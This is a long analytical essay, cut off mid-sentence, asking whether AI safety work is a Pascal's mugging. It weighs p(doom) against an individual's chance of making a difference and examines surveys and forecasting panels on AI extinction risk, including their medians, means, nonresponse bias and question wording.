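A person's p(doom) sets an upper limit on the chance they can assign to preventing catastrophe. Nobody can cut a 10% risk by more than ten percentage points, and if the risk is tiny, the chance of preventing it must be tiny too. But the chance of prevention can also be tiny when the risk is high. The Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable one day, and no one alive has a realistic chance of stopping it. The usual reply to the Pascalian charge, that people who worry about AI put the risk at 10% or more, is therefore incomplete, because it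 doesn't show that anyone has a realistic chance of reducing that risk.

### The coin at the end of time

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a story to make this objection. He takes the danger seriously, and he wrote *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a defence of strong longtermism, with Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

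In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven (heads) or hell (tails). A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a bajillion (a made-up, enormous number) that he is telling the truth, but he points out that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. You say this sounds like Pascal's mugging. He answers that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

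That answer should not persuade anyone to hand over a wallet. Your chance of making a difference is the chance that the stranger controls the coin times the 50% chance that it would otherwise have landed tails. If hell were certain instead of a 50% chance, your chance of making a difference would double but still be negligible. A reader on LessWrong at first suspected that the story was misleading because it involved God, but came to agree that the offer would be just as bad if an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

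Thornley nevertheless thinks that the Pascalian charge against AI safety work is wrong. He argues that the outcome is still undecided and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence them indirectly. This is the weakest part of the post. If each person in a chain of four links has a 1% chance of persuading the next, the chance that the message gets through is one in 100 million, and the person at the end still has to be able to prevent the catastrophe. One in 100 million is far more than one in a bajillion, and people have more than one chain of acquaintances, but closeness to power doesn't by itself show that a reader's chance of preventing catastrophe is anywhere near p(doom).

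One commenter complained that the post attacked a straw man, because everyone they knew who disliked donating to AI safety already thought the chance of influencing the outcome was too low. Thornley's point still holds, because if those people are typical, citing a high p(doom) doesn't address their objection.

### What a government can change

Another reader replied that people usually say "p(doom) is high" in arguments about policy. Critics there often accept that strong action would reduce the danger and doubt only that the danger is likely enough to justify it, so a high p(doom), if correct, would resolve their objection.

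The exchange ended with a distinction between what one person can do and what the world or the US government can do. When an individual worries about falling for a Pascal's mugging, the reply has to assume that if doom is likely, that person can probably avert it. This premise is far too doubtful to leave unstated. When the worry is about the world or the US government, the reply assumes that the world or the government can probably avert doom if it is likely, which both sides accepted as safe enough to take for granted.

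Governments seem able to reduce the risk, since they can inspect companies, license them and forbid them to release a system, but that doesn't show that a particular law would work. Suppose the risk is 10% and a law would prevent one in 20 catastrophes. The law would then cut the risk by half a percentage point, saving 40 million lives in expectation among people now alive. If it were a hundred times less effective, the figure would be 400,000. Neither estimate depends on a tiny probability, though the first assumes a good deal about how well the law works.

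### Small contributions to a large reduction

Governments act because officials draft laws, researchers test systems and voters write letters, and each of these people has only a small chance of being decisive. A reader of Thornley's post offered a variation on the coin story to show why this need not matter. Suppose there are a huge number of separate chances to hand over a wallet, and taking all of them is certain to send everyone to heaven. Somebody who refused each one as a Pascal's mugging would leave everyone's fate to the coin to save some wallets. The reader thought that a worry that leads to this result is a mistake.

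The same reasoning works with more realistic numbers. If 10,000 people together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each of them cuts it by one in a million on average. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected lives saved per contributor. Few careers save that many, and this estimate excludes people not yet born.

*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* similarly argues that people can divide a precaution as finely as they like, and that any useful programme looks Pascalian once they divide it into enough pieces. Lewis therefore suggests that the worry doesn't apply if at least one reasonable way of dividing the work gives a probability of one in a million or more. He adds that safety engineering normally feels Pascalian, since a system that needs one hero to save the day is badly designed.

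However, the average can overstate what one more person would add. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, expect such work to have diminishing returns because sensible funders pay for the best projects first. For example, if the reduction in risk grew with the square root of the number of people, the 10,001st person would add about half the average, or 4,000 expected lives. The calculation also assumes that 10,000 people can reduce the risk by a full percentage point. If they can't reduce it at all, the expected number of lives saved per person is zero, however high p(doom) is.

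People who accept such figures still disagree about whether to call them Pascalian. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter guessed that almost any individual working on AI safety reduces the risk by about 50 in a million or less, and said that spending a career this way seemed pretty Pascalian. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that 50 in a million is one in 20,000, and that people would not normally use the word for entering a lottery with those odds if the prize more than covered the cost of the tickets. They also do not normally use it for voting, fighting in a war or campaigning for a policy that might reduce the chance of nuclear war.

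The commenter answered that it depends on how much a person stakes. Voting takes little time, but a career is a lot to stake on odds of one in 20,000. People who vote or fight may also have other motives, such as doing their part, and may never have worked out their chance of deciding the outcome. It is reasonable to be reluctant to stake one's own career on such odds, and someone who feels this way might prefer a job in which they can see the results. But the same odds would be Pascalian for the researcher and unremarkable for the foundation that pays 10,000 researchers, so this reluctance gives the foundation no reason to stop paying.

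### Work that makes things worse

All these calculations assume that the work either helps or does nothing, just as the stranger in the alley either fixes the coin or fails to. A commenter on Thornley's post objected that AI safety is different, because work with a small chance of averting doom also has a small chance of causing it. According to the commenter, most people in the field think that some respected projects are increasing the danger, but they disagree about which ones. For instance, a method for making AI systems more obedient might prevent an accident, or it might help a company sell a more dangerous system sooner. The person who replied accepted that anyone entering the field should consider both chances.

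The quantity to multiply by eight billion is then

(chance that the act prevents a catastrophe) − (chance that the act causes one).

If someone's work has a three-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-a-million chance of causing it, the work reduces the risk of extinction by a net one in a million. A modest error in either estimate could mean that the work actually increases the risk.

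Adding more people doesn't solve this problem if they all share the same mistake. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the 10,000 people cut the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance that they raise it by the same amount. The expected cut falls to 0.2 percentage points, which is 1,600 lives saved per person instead of 8,000. At even odds it would be zero, and at worse odds they shouldn't do the work because it would raise the expected risk. Governments face the same difficulty, since a badly written law could drive the most dangerous research somewhere with no inspectors.

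Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. People who try to make something safer usually have some idea of how to do it. But good intentions are only weak evidence that a particular project will help, especially when experienced colleagues think it harmful. Uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms is a better objection than the comparison with Pascal, because it would apply equally if p(doom) were 50%.

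### Comparing AI safety work with voting

Defenders of long-shot work often point to elections. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used forecasts from a week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide it. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would be tied in that case. They put the chance of being decisive at one in 60 million for the average voter and about one in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Neyman (2024) estimated the chance that an extra vote in Pennsylvania would be decisive at one in 3 million, then raised this to about one in a million a week before polling day.

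Such odds can justify voting because the outcome affects so many people. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth $500 to the country. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord of a more general relationship. If an election is decided by a simple count and the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, the chance of a decisive vote is at least roughly 2*q*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *q* is the underdog's chance of winning. The total benefit grows in proportion to *n*, which offsets the smaller chance of deciding a larger election, so a vote stays about equally worthwhile.

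In the example of the 10,000 people, each person's average contribution of one in a million is as large as the chance that a well-placed vote decides a national election. Anyone who dismisses that contribution purely because it is small would also have to dismiss most votes in national elections.

But the election estimates have much better support. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) explain in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* that statisticians can use ordinary election data to estimate the chance of a decisive vote, even though no such vote has ever been cast. A commenter on Neyman's post did this for Pennsylvania in 2024. The commenter predicted each candidate's total with a typical error of 80,000 or 90,000 votes, and from this calculated that the chance of an exact tie was about one in 306,000. Multiplying by a 35% chance that a tied Pennsylvania would decide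 the presidency gave one in 874,000. The commenter later checked the predictions against the count, and both candidates' totals were within the expected error.

Nobody can check a claim that one researcher cuts the risk from AI by one in a million the way they can check the odds that one vote decides an election. No known rule converts research papers into safety as a count converts ballots into a winner. A vote also certainly moves the chosen candidate closer to winning, even if the voter has misjudged who would govern better, and voting takes an hour at most.

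One reader of Lewis's essay proposed that a probability is Pascalian only if it is both tiny and poorly grounded. By this test, a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction would be acceptable if it came from good astronomical records, but the same figure for AI would not be. Lewis agreed that the quality of the evidence matters, but preferred to shrink a poorly grounded estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then take it at face value. A researcher who starts from one in a million could end up at one in a billion, which is eight lives saved in expectation.

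### When future generations enter the sum

Saving eight lives in expectation is a modest result for a career. Strong longtermism makes the number enormous again by counting everyone who might live if humanity survives. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which allows 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, then saves 100 million lives in expectation, compared with 80 if we count only people alive today.

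Bostrom's larger figure is at least 10⁵² lives, in a future where most minds run on computers. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being correct and considers reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, and does not use p(doom) in the calculation. Bostrom writes that one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. His inputs actually multiply to 10³⁰, but the discrepancy does not affect this conclusion because both numbers are far greater than the population of the Earth.

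Greaves and MacAskill use less extreme probabilities. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century and estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes, which gives a reduction of one in 100,000. They compare this with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The value of the AI spending depends almost entirely on how many people one counts:

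| People counted | Expected lives saved per $100 of AI safety spending |
|---|---|
| Alive now (8 × 10⁹) | 0.008 |
| Future people, restricted estimate (10¹⁴) | 100 |
| Future people, low estimate (10¹⁸) | 1 million |
| Future people, main estimate (10²⁴) | 1 trillion |

The first row applies their figures to the present population, assuming the catastrophe kills everyone. Mosquito nets are better by a factor of three in that row, but worse by a factor of 40 trillion in the last row.

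The main estimate depends heavily on unlikely futures. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives by itself, so the largest future that anyone takes seriously tends to determine the total. The reader who objected to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* was objecting to this reliance on a small chance of a vast future. Greaves and MacAskill share some of this concern, so they include the restricted estimate, which assumes only ten billion people per century on Earth for a million years. On that estimate, spending on AI is still 4,000 times better than spending on the nets.

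They also consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, but they answer that society's chance of making a difference is not especially small. People wear helmets when cycling 35 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and $1 billion of AI safety spending has ten times that chance of averting a catastrophe. But a donor who gives $10,000 towards the billion has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting one, and they admit that few everyday decisions rely on such low odds. They are inclined to trust their conclusion about society and distrust intuitions about very low probabilities, so they tentatively conclude that the donor should give too. Readers who doubt that conclusion about the donor can still accept the argument for government spending.

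Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% can reject the appeal to future generations. They might think that extinction is bad because of the people it kills and that nobody is worse off for never having existed, that value has an upper limit, or that nobody can say how many people will live in a million years. None of these views lowers the 10%, and at that probability, the lives of people alive today may be enough to justify the spending. If $1 billion still averts 1% of catastrophes, the return rises from 0.008 lives per $100 to 0.8, which is 32 times the return on mosquito nets.

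The comparison then depends on the 1% figure, for which Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. If the money averts only 0.001% of catastrophes, the cost of saving a life rises from $125 to $125,000, and the nets save about 30 times as many lives per dollar.

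## What surveys of AI researchers found

The calculations so far assumed risks of 5% or 10%. In an October 2023 survey, more than half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparable at 5% or higher. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran that survey and earlier ones in 2016 and 2022. She ran another in 2024, but its results do not seem to have been published, although she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that they were coming soon.

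A 5% chance is far too large for a Pascalian argument, but it is harder to tell what the researchers meant by 5% and whether they had good reasons for it.

### Who answered and what they saw

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys in detail. In 2023 the researchers tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They wrote to about 20,000 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded (15%). In 2022 they had written to a random half of the people who had published at two of those conferences, and 738 responded (17%). According to AI Impacts, the 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate.

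All respondents received a general question about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that HLMI will eventually exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

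Each respondent also saw one of three questions about extinction, picked at random. About half were asked how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A quarter were asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is to cause that outcome. The remaining quarter saw the first question with "within the next 100 years" added.

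| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The lower rows have fewer answers because fewer people saw those questions, not because people refused to answer. About 97% of respondents answered the general question, and 95% answered whichever extinction question they saw. Grace and colleagues describe the last column in one place as people who gave "greater than" 10% and elsewhere as people who gave at least 10%. Only the second description fits the median of 10% in the third row.

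The median probability was higher for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI in general. This is inconsistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, but the inconsistency is smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median doubled when the share giving at least 10% rose from just under half (47%) to just over half (51%).

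### One set of answers, three headlines

The median answer to the first extinction question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5%, their mean is about 16%, and four of the ten give at least 10%. A newspaper could accurately report that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, that the average estimate is 16%, or that 40% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. The two highest answers account for almost three-quarters of the mean. If both were 20% instead, the mean would fall to about 8%, but the median and the share at 10% or more would not change.

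An official who gave every researcher's opinion equal weight would use the mean to calculate expected deaths, while one who suspected that the extreme answers were careless would prefer the median. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% shows that worry is common, but it does not distinguish an answer of 10% from one of 90%.

The mean also depends on how the question is asked. It was 9% for the general question and 16.2% for the first extinction question. One would expect the general question to get higher answers, because it assumes that HLMI arrives and includes extremely bad outcomes other than extinction. Perhaps respondents assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes.

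The measures can also move separately over time. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three published surveys, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Whether researchers appear to have become less worried therefore depends on the measure used.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These views are consistent, because a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome can matter even when a good outcome is more likely.

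### Extinction and disempowerment

The three extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would include a future in which people survive but machines make every important decision and nobody can take back control. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived.

Nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction itself. AI Impacts suspects the fraction is low, since some respondents mentioned other risks in comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about outcomes other than extinction. The general question has the same problem, because it includes human extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

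This affects the earlier calculations, which multiplied a probability by eight billion deaths. If only a fifth of a 5% estimate is for extinction, the expected loss from extinction is 80 million lives, not 400 million. A 1% chance is still far too high to be Pascalian, and permanent disempowerment might be nearly as bad as extinction. But headlines that say researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity overstate the survey result, because the 5% also covers disempowerment.

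The word "catastrophic" can cover even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 AI experts answered the same questions over several rounds. They gave each of 24 risks a more than 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes. For five of the risks, including environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment, the chance exceeded 10% even with pragmatic precautions. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70%. The experts presumably had in mind risks that overlap, or disasters well short of extinction, so these figures should not be used in a calculation about eight billion deaths.

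### Lower and higher answers from other groups

Other surveys of researchers have found less concern. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, 524 researchers from two of the same conferences answered a very similar question about the long-run effects of HLMI. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. That is less than half the AI Impacts figure, but an expected-value argument that works at 5% will often work at 2% too.

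In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, only 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". This result is hard to compare with the others because the question didn't ask for a probability, and someone who put the chance at 2% might not call it plausible. An all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the question set a lower bar than extinction, which makes it more striking that 64% disagreed. However, only about 5% of the intended population took part, so nonresponse is a worse problem for this survey than for those by AI Impacts.

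Answers can differ greatly between groups even within one survey. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Attendees of Oxford conferences on general AI, which the two had hosted or organised, gave an average 24% chance of an "existential catastrophe" if machines came to match typical humans in most professions. The 29 respondents from a list of the field's 100 most cited authors gave 8%, and members of the Greek association for AI gave 6%. The overall average of 18% therefore depends heavily on how many people from each group replied.

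The same effect is much stronger among people who work on the danger. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023. The question covered all causes, not just AI, so each estimate could include the risk from engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

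Brennan doubted the high numbers in the interviews because the field attracts people who already expect disaster, and the same doubt applies to this survey. One critic said the organisers had chosen invitees partly for sharing a set of ideas, and had encouraged them to read memos by the most prominent supporters of those ideas. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk would attract people who worry about it, but doubted that the memos had much influence. None of this shows that 25% is too high. The people at the summit may know the arguments better than anyone else, but the survey cannot show whether their estimates come from that knowledge or from the beliefs that drew them to the field.

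Audiences at public events also select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a discussion at Harvard, attendees gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the first extinction question. The adapted question added a remark about AI development continuing unimpeded, which may have raised the answers, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. But the gap between 16% and 50% mostly shows that an average means little without a description of who answered.

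*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster. Different questions and samples could explain some of this change. Researchers may also want a slowdown because of unemployment or misuse, so the newer poll does not measure the probability they give to extinction.

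### Why experts disagree

Even among well-known computer scientists, estimates of the risk range from 99% (Roman Yampolskiy) to less than 1% (Yann LeCun). Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, two-thirds of them academics, about the beliefs behind such differences. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements but were not required to give a probability. Certain answers tended to occur together.

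Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The division was not absolute. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

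Many respondents did not know the main ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, or knew little more than the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

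Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, though the evidence for this is rather weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. In addition, most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

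Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed. A few pages may not be enough to change how somebody thinks about AI, and fewer than 90 people reached the final part of the survey. Still, if sceptics just hadn't heard the arguments, reading one should have made more difference. It seems more likely that the two groups disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be, and that how probable they think catastrophe is depends largely on that.

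### The 85% who did not respond

Critics often object that worried researchers were more likely to answer the AI Impacts surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined because many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation. She suspects surveys like this attract junior people, who get less email, and people who are keen to be heard. She also points out that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics.

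Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of bias. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They offered $50 for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes, and sent at least four reminders. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

They also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to respond. Those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But this hardly affects the results, because 59% of the senior researchers who responded gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among researchers with 20 or more years in their field, the share was somewhat lower, at 48%. People working in industry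 were also under-represented, but the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia.

These checks cannot rule out a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents with the same job and number of citations. But the difference would have to be large to make high estimates of the risk rare. If researchers who give at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 17% instead of 38%. That would be a serious error in the survey, but roughly one in six AI researchers would still put the chance at 10% or more.

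The best check on whether campaigners skewed the results is to look at respondents who had thought little about the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who had thought about them little or very little, the median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole group. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about the danger, so AI Impacts concludes that campaigners did not produce the 5%.

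That convincingly answers the charge of bias, but it weakens the survey in another way. If people who had barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, their 5% cannot be the result of long study. This group included anyone who chose "I can't remember thinking about this". Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%, which could mean that the danger seems greater to people who study it closely, or that worried people spend more time thinking about it.

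### Whether researchers can estimate the risk

Other critics say that no survey could produce a meaningful number here. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism or what the AI could do and when. Dietterich objected that some questions assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully. The median completion time for the whole survey was 16 minutes, which suggests that he is right.

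Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to the general question but not to the three extinction questions. Those do not assume that anyone will build HLMI, and the answers to them were no lower. Van Erven's point is harder to answer. A question that names no mechanism covers all of them, and a government deciding on precautions would want to know that overall risk. But such a question also lets people pick a number without thinking of any way the disaster could happen. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. That justifies asking the question but does not make the answers reliable.

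Some critics are also suspicious of the surveys' funding, because some of it came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI. AI Impacts replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that to reduce bias it spent about $100,000 of it on paying respondents. Randomly assigning questions and publishing the anonymised data are better safeguards, because outsiders can check them.

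Someone who thinks that extinction is extremely unlikely might write 5% because it sounds low, when one in a million would be closer to their real opinion. Surveys could therefore make a Pascalian bet look like a substantial probability. In an earlier, separate experiment, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

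AI Impacts replies that anyone with a minute probability in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which would be strange if they too had meant something tiny. This seems right about rounding, but the experiment suggests a deeper problem, which is that some people have no stable estimate to round. AI researchers have more practice with numbers than most people, and those who had thought longest about the subject gave higher answers, which is not what one would expect if careful thought led people to a tiny probability. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers, though it would be cheap to do.

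Their other forecasts also give reasons for caution. In 2023, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. They gave the same chance for every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The forecasts also depended on how the survey asked about dates. People asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability expected it about twice as soon as people asked for its probability by a given year.

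Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers are not trained forecasters and that their answers are inconsistent, but reply that the average of many poor guesses is often better than the individual guesses. Averaging works when the errors are independent. If everyone has read the same news stories, or answers 5% when asked about something frightening and unlikely, adding another thousand respondents does not make the average more accurate. Forecasters with proven records have given much lower estimates of the probability of extinction than the researchers did.

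They also argue that governments cannot avoid guessing, because leaving AI unregulated relies on a guess that the risk is small. That is a reason to take the surveys seriously when nothing better is available, but it doesn't justify using a figure of 5% to calculate the cost of a law to the nearest million dollars.

### The same question for language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the first extinction question, word for word, to 241 language models (the systems behind chatbots) from 33 developers. Kauk asked each model for a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation, and repeated every query five times. The median probability was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. In 88% of the answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

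Kauk does not treat these closely matching answers as independent judgements. Language models learn from large collections of human writing, which may well include the survey question and its published results. About 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train their models to respond in certain ways, which could make the answers more alike. If 241 people all repeated a figure from the same article, their agreement would add little evidence beyond the article itself.

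More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that more capable systems may have some knowledge of what they can do, but says the results do not establish this. One way to test it would be to train a model without any published estimates and see whether it still gives 10%. Until somebody does that, the models' 10% should not count as independent evidence alongside the surveys. It could also do some harm by giving people who ask a chatbot about the risk the false impression that researchers agree.

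### What a sincere 5% is worth

The researchers seem to have answered sincerely. They responded anonymously, their payment did not depend on their answers, and 70% of those asked about AI safety research wanted society to prioritize it more. They were not panicking either, since 55% of those asked in 2023 thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

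This is enough to rebut the claim that concern about AI always rests on minute probabilities, since thousands of researchers with no special interest in the danger gave a median of at least 5%. It does not answer the critic who told Yudkowsky that the real mistake in a Pascalian bet is setting the probability too high. Most respondents had little practice in forecasting and spent a few minutes at most on the question, and none had to give a reason. To find out whether 5% is roughly right, a government would have to examine the arguments behind it and ask people whose forecasts on other questions have been accurate.

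## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels found

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a *global catastrophe*, meaning an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. The institute published these results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

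*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that began that year with 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. Its monthly surveys also go to members of the public and to *superforecasters*, people with top-ranked records of accuracy on short-range questions about world events. Panel members can explain their forecasts in writing, so their answers probably involve more thought than an answer of 5% in AI Impacts' 16-minute survey.

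### Slow and rapid progress

In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of an AI-related global catastrophe:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

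Each figure assumes its scenario comes true, so a reader who wants one number also has to estimate how fast AI will improve. Someone who thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities would put the chance by 2100 at 6%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

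An event that just meets the definition of a global catastrophe would kill 800 million of the eight billion people alive, which is far short of extinction. A 10% chance of a global catastrophe therefore means an expected loss of at least 80 million lives, compared with 800 million for a 10% chance of extinction. At 2%, the expected loss is at least 16 million. Both probabilities are still far too large for a Pascalian argument, but anyone who quotes the panel's 10% as the chance that AI kills everyone is misreporting it.

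Assuming rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters, who have a reputation for dismissing the danger from AI, gave the highest estimate of the three groups. Their doubts seem to be about how severe a disaster could be.

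### The 2022 tournament

That reputation comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, explained its origins in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Toby Ord had recently published a book with his own estimates of the main risks to humanity, and people were quoting them widely. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could not find any systematic attempt to ask a large group the same questions, so they organised one.

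Roughly half of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts in private, then joined online teams to compare reasons and revise their numbers. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They counted AI as having caused extinction if it reduced the human population to below 5,000.

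Long-range forecasts are hard to reward because a forecast about 2100 can't be checked until then. For dates after 2030, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' answers most accurately scored highest. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

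Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

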